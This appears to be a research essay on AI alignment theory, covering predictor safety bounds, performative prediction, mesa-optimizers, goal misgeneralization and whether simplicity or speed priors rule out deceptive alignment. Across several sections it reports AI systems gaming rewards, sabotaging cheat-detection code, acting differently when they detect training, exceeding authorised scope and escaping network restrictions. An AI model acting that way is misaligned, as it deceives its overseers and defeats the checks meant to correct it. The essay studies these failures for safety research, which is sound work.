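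Like the 2020 argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defends a system that only predicts. But it treats goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified ("implicit-goal misalignment") as distinct from honest error and misuse. It traces part of this danger to data fitting itself, because a model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. To address this, it proposes recording most texts as claims that somebody made, so that the predictor has to explain them instead of continuing them.

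The paper also addresses which predictors training is likely to select, which Theorem 1 does not cover. It groups predictors by their loss. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that fraction. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The paper argues that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false predictions, and that *C* is small because consequence-invariant training does not reward such coordination. It does not measure either quantity in a real network.

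A predictor with no goals can still become part of an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a user could ask the predictor how to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. No constraint on how the predictor learned would prevent this.

### Checking simulated behaviour by hand

A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator influences the states it meets there, so the argument for Theorem 1 does not apply. Theorem 2 instead assumes a human reviewer who can tell whether any given simulated sequence is aligned. The reviewer checks at least ln(1/ν)/δ randomly drawn sequences of the policy's behaviour. If the reviewer approves all of them, then with probability at least 1 − ν the policy's distribution in the simulator is δ-aligned.

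For δ = 0.001 and ν = 0.01, this test takes 4,606 sequences. As in the PAC bound, if more than 1 sequence in 1,000 were catastrophic, the chance of drawing 4,606 acceptable ones in a row would be less than 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁶, or just under 1%. As with the Aligned-PAC tests, the number of sequences needed does not depend on the hypothesis class. Unlike Theorem 1, this provides a test that a dangerous policy can fail.

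A reviewer who spent five minutes on each sequence would need about 384 hours. But a fleet of cars that met this standard could still have 1,000 catastrophes in a million trips. Lowering δ to one in a million would require reviewing 4.6 million sequences, which would take one person about 190 years of full-time work.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the assumption about the reviewer holds in general. They describe a chatbot rewarded for making people happy. It learns that people are happier when they are less intelligent, so it steers conversations to make them less intelligent. If the simulator does not explicitly model intelligence, the reviewer sees only happy users. They call this "the matrix problem", after the film, and do not resolve when a human check is valid.

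If the reviewer notices a catastrophic sequence only half the time, the evaluators need 9,211 sequences instead of 4,606. No number of sequences is enough if there is one kind of harm the reviewer can never see.

A policy may also act differently outside the simulator. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, a research lead at the coding company Cursor, reports that a model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. Approved sequences from a simulator are therefore weaker evidence of how such a model will act outside it.

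### Reinforcement learning on live users

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worried most about a combination of the two methods, in which a company fits a reasonably good product to data, releases it to millions of people, and then continues to train it by reinforcement in the world. They warned that this needed no scientific advance beyond the technology of 2020. Human review offers no protection, because producing the sequences for review could itself do harm. They concluded that training a reinforcement learner in the real world is categorically unsafe.

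Developers of leading models now routinely follow data fitting with reinforcement learning, much of it in simulated or closed environments. Cursor also trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of live users, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from user interactions, converts the responses into rewards, adjusts the model, runs automated tests and releases the new version. Simulated coding environments remain the primary training method, but they reproduce the user much less accurately than the computer.

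In a comparison on live users, the method increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The model also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues corrected the reward in both cases.

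They argue that live users make such tricks harder to hide, because people who want working code will complain. That is plausible for broken commands, but it offers little protection against the imagined chatbot, whose users would be pleased with it. Composer is also a capable system. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the later Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, against 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at their highest settings.

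Training a learner in an isolated environment helps only if the learner cannot get out of it. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was meant to train on a stored copy of the web got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. The company said that its reward already penalised this behaviour correctly, but it still stopped the run and paused other training of its most capable models.

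### When predictions change the data

The proof of Theorem 1 also fails if predictions influence the examples. Researchers call this influence performative prediction, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says that it is common and occurs whenever a prediction concerns people.

Suppose a traffic service forecasts the number of cars that will cross a bridge. If it forecasts *f* cars, some drivers stay away and 9,000 − *f*/2 arrive. When it forecasts 9,000, only 4,500 arrive. After retraining on that result, the service forecasts 4,500 and 6,750 arrive. In the next rounds 5,625 and then about 6,188 arrive, and the numbers settle at 6,000, where the forecast equals the number of cars that arrive.

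Retraining does not always converge. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents a theorem that it does if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and β how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data. For the bridge with a squared loss, γ = β and ε = 1/2, so the gap between the forecast and 6,000 halves each round. If 15,000 − 1.5*f* cars arrived instead, a forecast of 6,000 would still be correct, but the gap would grow by half each round. The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which neural networks generally lack.

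Each retraining round fits a fixed dataset, so Theorem 1 applies to each round separately, but the series of rounds still changes how many people cross the bridge.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a new model to achieve a low error after release. It can predict current data well, which they call learning, or it can change the data so that they become easier to predict, which they call steering. If θ is the new model, φ the current one and *D*(θ) the data that result from releasing θ, then

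error of θ after release = error of θ on *D*(φ) + (error of θ on *D*(θ) − error of θ on *D*(φ)).

Learning lowers the first term, and steering lowers the bracketed expression. Ordinary data fitting lowers only the first term, because the learner has no data from *D*(θ) until the developers release θ.

An accurate forecast can still be undesirable. Suppose a widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail would make depositors withdraw their money, causing the failure, while a forecast that it will survive would keep them calm. Either forecast would be accurate once published. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves the choice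 between self-fulfilling forecasts to separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit.

### Hidden incentives to steer

Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner begins to steer. They call an incentive hidden if steering would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it would not. In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both at the current step is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step. Predicting that high adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the other number's variance from the next error.

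Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the current error, passed the test by predicting close to 0. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often steered. The loss and the hypothesis class had not changed, but the selection step favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made their later task easier.

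In a second test, an agent played repeated rounds against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but lowered the next round's reward by a full point, so an agent that learns only from its immediate reward should defect. Population-based training again produced the long-term strategy, cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, without any population. The Q-learning agents mostly repeated their last move, so they tended to cooperate in rounds where their earlier cooperation had already raised the reward. This made their estimates of the value of cooperating too high.

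Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones. Users' interests would therefore shift in any case, and the experiment tested whether selection through population-based training would increase the shift. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster and changed users' interests more. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%, so a weak recommender could pass a test for steering that a stronger version would fail.

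To reduce steering, they rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's steering benefited the next. This brought steering close to its ordinary level in the two simple tests, with some exceptions for small populations, but it did not work in the recommender. A hard constraint would have solved the first test completely, because a learner that cannot predict more than 0.5 cannot steer and can still give the correct answer of 0. Nobody knows which recommendations a similar constraint should exclude in a news recommender.

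Carroll and colleagues tried to estimate the shift in users' preferences directly. They trained a model of this shift on records of past behaviour, used it to predict the effect of a new recommender before its release, and penalised changes outside a range they defined as safe. In simulation, the model predicted users' responses to new recommenders well. The penalty discourages unsafe changes but does not rule them out, and it depends on a model of people that may be wrong.

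*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* instead restricts the training procedure. It bars developers from using errors made after deployment to choose among versions of the predictor, because that would reward steering, as population-based training does. It lets them add observations made after deployment to the dataset for a later training run. Successive predictors could still drift as the bridge forecasts did, although no single run would reward a predictor for causing the drift.

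## Why do neural networks leave room for many objectives?

The theorem about learners that only fit data does not determine what kind of calculation a neural network will learn. Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the network might learn to search internally for plans that score well by its own criterion. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion is a learned objective.

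Nobody writes the criterion a network uses to choose its output. Training compares networks only by their output, so any criterion that produces good output in training is acceptable. Suppose that during training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns the lamp on. A network that maximises light and one that maximises button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward. Their behaviour differs only when someone disconnects the button.

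### When would training favour a search?

A network can perform well without any search. Tic-tac-toe, for example, needs only a few fixed rules. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why harder tasks might be different. They measure optimisation in bits, one for each time a process halves the set of remaining options. A task comes in *N* varieties, each needing its own policy, and training has *P* bits to spend. Building a network that can do *x* bits of search for itself costs *f*(*x*) bits. Training divides what is left among the varieties, so each variety receives

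(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Training only has to produce the search once, but the search helps with every variety. Suppose, for illustration, that *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*². With 2 varieties, the best choice is *x* = 1, and search supplies 1 bit out of about 5,000. With 100 varieties, the best choice is *x* = 50, and search supplies 50 bits out of 125. With 200, the best choice is to use all of *P* on search.

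The model assumes that the difficulty of building a search hardly depends on how varied the task is. This assumption is questionable because a search helps only if the network can predict the result of each option, and prediction may be harder in a more varied world.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect capacity to matter. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the forum version of their argument, introduces the term *algorithmic range* for how wide a set of algorithms training can find, which the paper itself calls *model capacity*. Algorithmic range differs from the richness of a hypothesis class. A lookup table can reproduce any function, but always with the same algorithm of finding an entry and returning it. A recurrent network, which feeds its intermediate results back into the next round of calculation, can implement many more algorithms.

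A network that stores intermediate results also has more time to calculate before it answers. Search takes time, so Hubinger and colleagues expect such networks to be more likely to contain a search procedure. They also suggest that predicting people, who often act on goals, may require machinery for reasoning about goals, which the network could reuse to pursue goals of its own. A bias towards short programs might also favour search, since a general maze-solving procedure is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze.

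Reducing a network's capacity makes a search less likely, but it could also make any objective the network does learn less accurate. A network too small to represent the training objective accurately can only learn an approximation of it.

All of this was a hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer, because the term had no general, precise definition.

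### What a fixed number of layers excludes

Architecture does rule out some calculations. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which turn text into tokens and pass them through a series of layers. The number of layers is the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand, so a transformer can do many calculations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this limit implies. Theorists compare transformers with logic circuits, most importantly with a class called TC⁰. Circuits in this class have a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. They use NOT, AND and OR gates, and majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. A transformer that answers straight away can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision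 of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces each layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has a fixed depth.

If the precision is also fixed, the majority gates are no longer needed, and the transformer cannot decide whether most of the bits in an arbitrarily long string are 1s.

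TC⁰ probably excludes many useful calculations, such as working out the output of a long logic circuit in which each gate depends on earlier ones. Theorists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than PTIME, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that it is smaller at all.

The limit changes when the transformer writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and reads them back as input. The known results below are for an input of length *n* and precision that grows as log *n*.

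| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

The two middle rows assume a simplified form of attention, which averages over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved the result for polynomially many steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a related theorem, that a transformer with fixed precision and *T* intermediate steps can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can.

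The proofs show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A transformer has no tape, so at each step it records which symbol the machine wrote and which way the head moved. To take the next step, it adds up the earlier moves to find the head's current position, finds the previous time the head was there, and reads the symbol written then.

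These theorems describe what a transformer can compute with suitable parameters. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, they do not imply that training will find those parameters. The upper limits on what a transformer can compute are more useful for a guarantee, because training cannot produce a computation that no parameters can express. But letting a model reason in writing removes most of those limits, though a real model can still process only a finite length of text.

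### Limits on computation and limits on goals

Even the strictest of these limits does not separate safe goals from unsafe ones. Suppose a transformer reads a plan and must approve or reject it. Its layers turn the plan into a vector **x**, and the output stage described by Kolaitis and Sengupta computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*),

where **w** and *b* are parameters and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The transformer approves the plan if *p* is at least 1/2.

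Suppose some setting of the parameters approves exactly the safe plans. Reversing the signs of **w** and *b* turns *p* into 1 − *p*. The transformer then approves exactly the unsafe plans, except that its decisions don't change for plans where *p* was exactly 1/2. Its depth, size and precision stay the same, so a designer who limits only those quantities must allow both versions or neither. The same applies to a planner that picks the option with the highest score, because reversing the sign of the score makes it pick the option that originally scored lowest.

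A limit on computation can exclude goals that are too complicated to evaluate, but the intended goal may be one of them. "Go right" takes less calculation than "find the coin, wherever it is", and "do what the user would approve of on reflection" presumably takes far more than either. Tight limits can also make a system safer by making it worse at planning for any goal, including the planning its users want.

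### One architecture, several goals

In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, agents ran to the right instead of to the coin. A program generated the levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them. The agents were ordinary feedforward networks that received only the pixels on the screen.

Langosco and colleagues measured how thoroughly the agents ignored a randomly placed coin. For comparison, they estimated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if it were invisible. Even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end hit it more often than this estimate. They had evidently learned something about the coin, though not enough to make them seek it. Further tests suggested that the agents had learned to move right rather than to move to the wall at the end of the level.

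They also found that two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to move in a particular direction, while the critic, which estimates future reward to guide training, had learned to assign high value to a particular location. Such a system may therefore have no single objective.

In one maze experiment, the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials in which it had to cross the red line on the way. Both choices were consistent with training, because seeking yellow things and seeking diagonal lines had always earned the same reward. In another maze, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training, there were twice as many chests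 as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents usually gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

Langosco and colleagues showed that a few randomly placed coins in training could change the goal an agent learned. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level went on to find coins anywhere. Changing the learning method can also change the goal. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right pursued the coin when it was elsewhere, after a method called ACE let the agent continue learning on the new levels without reward.

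Training can leave behaviour undetermined even in networks that take no actions and have no goals in any interesting sense. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained an image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the parameters' starting values. The 50 versions scored almost the same on ordinary test images but differed much more on some kinds of distorted image. Networks that detected eye disease equally well in photographs from familiar cameras also differed on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. If the usual data and tests do not determine how a classifier treats a blurred photograph, there is little reason to expect them to determine what an agent pursues.

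### Plans inside small networks

The CoinRun results are evidence about behaviour, but testing whether a network plans internally requires a different kind of evidence. Some comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network trained on this game by rewards alone, with no built-in model of the rules or planning procedure. They trained probes, very simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity at each square which way it would push a box from there. The probes had only 160 parameters each, yet they did far better than similar ones that read the board itself. The plans they revealed grew forwards from the boxes and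 backwards from the targets, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could also steer the agent into following a different plan by altering the internal activity to encode it.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results on harder levels. The network has only 1.29 million parameters, yet a probe could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers rewrote the planned direction of a box, the box moved in the new direction in 49% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Some failures may reflect good play, since the interventions tended to fail when the new push would get a box stuck.

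The Sokoban network also supports the idea that more computation at run time favours planning. Six extra rounds of computation at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%. Without these extra rounds, the network sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Through training, the network had learned a way to get extra computation that the designers had not deliberately provided.

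It is less clear whether this is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search among options and an explicitly represented objective that scores them. Bush and colleagues say the procedure closely resembles a search from both ends at once. But Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an internal estimate of each plan's quality and did not find one. They also did not find the network holding several plans at once. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate competing plans and choose the best. It may instead extend and repair a single plan.

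*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial account of how a network trained to play the box-pushing game Sokoban makes plans. Certain channels in the network each represent a direction of movement. Learned connections between these channels extend paths one square at a time from the boxes and from the targets, and obstacles suppress the extension. In such a network, the goal of filling the targets may be only a rule about where paths start, so an auditor looking for a separate component that represents the objective could miss it.

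Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program whose network was built to win games rather than for research. The program combines this network with a conventional search through future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the search and examines the part of the network that suggests moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The transformer treats each square as a token, so the researchers could alter the network's information about one square at a time.

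They did this by copying in activity from a slightly altered position. The most revealing square was the one where the player's *second* move would land. Altering its activity in the tenth layer typically reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. No unrelated square had nearly as large an effect. A probe could also identify that second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. A transformer can therefore look ahead without outputting intermediate steps, at least over a few moves.

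However, Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines of play.

However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the same network had already computed the winning move, but the final output was a different move. The network's look-ahead still worked in these positions, but its later layers had shifted towards safe, quiet play. Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece. Pushing the network's activity away from safe play recovered the right move in 71.7% of cases.

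Leela also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the lost puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela played. The network had found the winning move but played a different one. Finding a planner inside a network, even one with a known and harmless aim, would therefore not be enough to predict what the network does. In chess the other influence was caution, but in another system it could be something worse.

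### Does gradient descent favour internal search?

Some alignment researchers doubt that ordinary training will often produce networks that search internally. Developers fix the number of layers and parameters in advance, so training doesn't directly reward a more compact or faster program. Gradient descent may also never reach a search algorithm if partial versions of it perform badly. On this view, a large network will usually become a huge collection of rules of thumb, which can reach almost any level of performance on realistic tasks. Hubinger and colleagues partly agreed, expecting most networks of the time to be such collections because developers spent vastly more computation on training them than on running them.

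One reply is that some tasks have no useful rules of thumb. Suppose a player adds "A" or "B" to a string ten times, and after each turn a computer scrambles the string with a cryptographic function. The player wins if the final string begins with a 1. No pattern connects the moves to the outcome, so a player who relies on patterns wins about half the time. A player who can run the function in advance and try out sequences will almost always find a winning one. Sceptics can fairly answer that practical problems are usually full of patterns.

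The Sokoban and chess networks are harder for the sceptics to explain away. In both, training produced representations of future moves that affect what the networks do, although nobody built these in. But these games suit planning unusually well, because their rules are exact, the whole board is visible, and a single mistake can decide the result. The networks also partly support the sceptics, because researchers have not yet found in either one the combination of a search procedure and one explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues described.

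The sceptics' argument is about what training usually produces. If only one training run in a thousand produced internal search with an unsafe objective, they would be right about the typical run, but a guarantee would still fail.

### Evidence from larger models

Rewarding a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave one of Anthropic's models documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks in which those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests, for instance by cooperating with malicious actors. When asked to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work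 in 12% of cases.

The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere. Changing the wording of the prompt altered what the model learned, even though the architecture and the reward stayed the same. This is a much larger version of the CoinRun result, and it is more worrying because the researchers had not rewarded the wider misbehaviour. It does not establish that the model had acquired a goal, since the model might instead have learned to imitate the sort of character that cheats.

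*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is important evidence about behaviour and a good reason for a developer to stop. But it raises the same difficulty, because a model that exceeds its authority might be pursuing a goal that the limits obstruct, repeating a habit that training happened to reward, or misjudging where the limits are. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to identify a suspected goal inside the model, change it, and see whether the behaviour changed to match, as they did with the plans of the Sokoban networks.

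## Does a preference for short or fast programs exclude deceptive ones?

Researchers cannot yet reliably identify a network's goals, so it would help if training disfavoured dangerous ones automatically. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training but would behave differently if it judged that training was over. Tests of behaviour during training cannot rule this out, because such a system passes them. A preference for short or fast programs might still disfavour such a system, since two programs with the same output can differ in length and running time.

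A preference for short or fast programs is only a soft bias. But if a learner always returned the shortest program, or always the fastest, that met some standard of performance, a proof that this program is never deceptive would guarantee that training could never select a deceptive one.

### Why short programs might be dangerous

The universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior, is an idealised method of prediction that takes the preference for short programs to its limit. It gives every program that prints a string of symbols a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the program's length in bits. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the totals for 01010 and 01011. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. Running time makes no difference, so a program that needs a billion years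 counts as much as one of the same length that finishes in a second.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces the debate to a 2016 blog post in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign". Mark Xu explains the argument more fully in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program could make the prediction by simulating the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the typing. The second program may be shorter, because the early universe is simpler to describe than a room with a person in it. A third could simulate a different and simpler universe, where intelligent beings evolve and run their own simulation of ours. Those beings could predict the typing correctly for years, then alter the prediction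 when somebody relies on it for an important decision.

The numbers behind this argument are guesses. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes might specify a simple universe that produces such beings, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. He estimates that describing the circumstances of an important decision takes roughly a million bytes. If these estimates are right, specifying the extra universe adds very little to the length of any program that predicts well.

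Xu argues that a predictor needs no extra instruction to turn bad at some point, in response to the objection that such an instruction would make it longer than a predictor that stays good. The program contains only the rules of the other universe, and its inhabitants work out for themselves that they should predict well for now. Deceptive alignment could arise in the same way, from a planner and a goal, without any code specifically for deception.

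Cole Wyeth long doubted the argument but partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior leaves out the fact that any real predictor is a machine inside the world it predicts. Wyeth thinks this might give the strange hypotheses too much weight. But the other universe would have to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly and offer vast computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and notes that no machine in our universe could run it exactly.

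The same worry applies to shorter and more familiar programs. Suppose training returns the shortest program that can lead people out of any building. For illustration, let a general planner take 10,000 bits, the goal "lead people to safety" 500 bits, and the goal "keep the battery full" 10 bits. A robot with the battery goal might still lead people to safety in training, if it worked out that its developers would otherwise replace it. Its program is 490 bits shorter than the program with the safety goal, so the universal prior would give it about 3 × 10¹⁴⁷ times as much weight.

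Hubinger presents the general form of this argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He argues that short programs can be powerful planners, that many planners with goals of their own would have a reason to do well in training, and that most simple goals are not the intended one. He adds that the argument does not straightforwardly apply to actual machine learning systems.

### Christiano's question about minimal circuits

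The battery robot's program is short because it works out each time why it should behave well, which takes computation. Paul Colognese's *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022) describes the resulting hope that a training process favouring programs that use less computation may avoid selecting deceptive ones.

Christiano had put the idea more precisely in *Open question* (2018). A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and the minimal circuit for a problem is the one that solves it with the fewest gates. He asked whether a minimal circuit could be a "daemon", meaning a program that has its own aims and solves the problem only because doing so serves them.

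He argues informally that it could not. Suppose a circuit uses 50,000 gates to predict a person's behaviour and another 2,000 to decide whether to predict well. During training, the decision is always yes. An engineer could replace the 2,000 gates with a fixed "yes" and get a smaller circuit that predicts equally well, so the original was not minimal. The smaller circuit cannot decide to predict badly, because the part that made the decision is gone.

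In a real circuit, however, the deciding and the predicting could be tangled together, or even scrambled by cryptography, so that no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into a smaller circuit that still works. This possibility blocks the most natural kind of proof, which would take any daemon and construct the smaller circuit. A smaller circuit might still exist, and a less direct proof might show that it does. No one had an exact definition of a daemon either. Christiano suspected that minimal circuits are safe but left the question open. He did not think it mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, but he hoped that work on it would help with harder problems.

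### Hubinger's reply

A circuit could use a built-in learning procedure to find a policy for each problem and then run that policy, instead of solving the problem directly. Hubinger's reply to Christiano starts from this possibility.

A circuit might have to perform many tasks in which it receives some labelled images and must label a new one. It could store a separate rule for each task, or it could contain a single learner that works out the rule from the labelled images. If each stored rule takes 1,000 gates and the learner takes a million in total, storing the rules for 100 tasks needs only 100,000 gates, a tenth as many as the learner. At 1,000 tasks, both designs need the same number of gates. At 10,000 tasks, the stored rules need 10 million gates, ten times as many as the learner.

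The smallest learner will not usually find the smallest rules. Suppose it tests candidate rules one after another, and each test needs its own gates because a circuit has no loops. Testing 100 candidates of 500 gates each takes 50,000 gates and finds a working rule. The best rule has only 50 gates, but finding it takes a million tests, which require at least 50 million gates. A minimal circuit would therefore use the 500-gate rule. In general, it would run whatever policy is easiest to find, and Hubinger suspects that such policies tend to be short programs. If so, a preference for fast programs would bring back the danger of short ones.

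The proof itself is brief. Hubinger assumes that the minimal circuit for some set of *n* tasks works by learning, and that on one of these tasks its learning yields a deceptive policy. He joins the tasks into a single large task, which begins by picking one of the originals at random and never moves from one to another. If each is equally likely, the expected reward of a policy π on the joined task is

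*R*(π) = (*R*₁(π) + *R*₂(π) + … + *R*ₙ(π)) / *n*,

where *R*ᵢ(π) is its expected reward on task *i*. This is also its average over the separate tasks. A circuit therefore meets the required standard on the joined task exactly when it meets the same average on the set, and the smallest such circuit is the same in both cases. That circuit is deceptive on one of the original tasks. Hubinger counts a policy as deceptive if it is deceptive in at least one situation, so the minimal circuit for the joined task is deceptive.

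In this scenario, the circuit searches for a policy that solves the task, and the problem is the policy it finds. The circuit as a whole has no hidden aim. Requiring good average performance also does little to prevent this, since complete failure on one task in 10,000 barely lowers the average.

### Two objections from the comments

Readers of the post questioned whether the fastest program would learn at all. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write one directly, but a directly written classifier would be faster than a program that has to train one first. Christiano argues that a minimal circuit would omit gates that decide whether to behave well, because they are wasted. By the same logic, it should also omit the search and keep only its result.

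Hubinger answered that this fails when there are enough tasks. For example, no table can list the lowest point of every possible bowl-shaped function, and he would be surprised if anything much faster than gradient descent could find all those points. The critic accepted that a plain table would fail there, but still expected a collection of good shortcuts to beat learning.

The answer depends largely on how one measures speed. A circuit's gate count includes gates that the current task doesn't need, whereas a program on an ordinary computer can skip unneeded operations. With a table of 10,000 stored rules, such a program could find the right rule in about 14 yes-or-no comparisons and then run its 1,000 operations, which is far quicker than a million operations of learning. Counting gates can therefore favour the learner even when counting time favours the table. But a table has no answer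 for a task that nobody stored, so a strong enough preference for speed might remove deception only by removing the ability to generalise.

Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception. Every step remains valid if "deceptive" is replaced throughout by "prints the word *banana*". The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit learns. It shows that if the minimal circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task has a deceptive minimal circuit. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a set with one member. The theorem therefore shows that two open questions are equivalent, but it doesn't answer either.

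Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, but said that learning made the premise plausible in the case of deception. That is a reasonable defence, but the argument then depends entirely on the premise, and the post gives no concrete set of tasks that satisfies it. The reply does show that a safety proof would have to cover every policy the minimal circuit might learn, as well as show that the circuit itself wastes no gates on scheming.

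### Attempts to make the preference carry over

Hubinger called the missing property "forwarding the guarantee". A preference has this property if the search that best satisfies it also applies it to whatever the search is looking for. In the example above, the learner uses 50,000 gates to test candidate policies and 500 to run the one it selects. Halving the size of the selected policy would shrink the total by only 0.5%, so a preference for small circuits puts little pressure on that policy.

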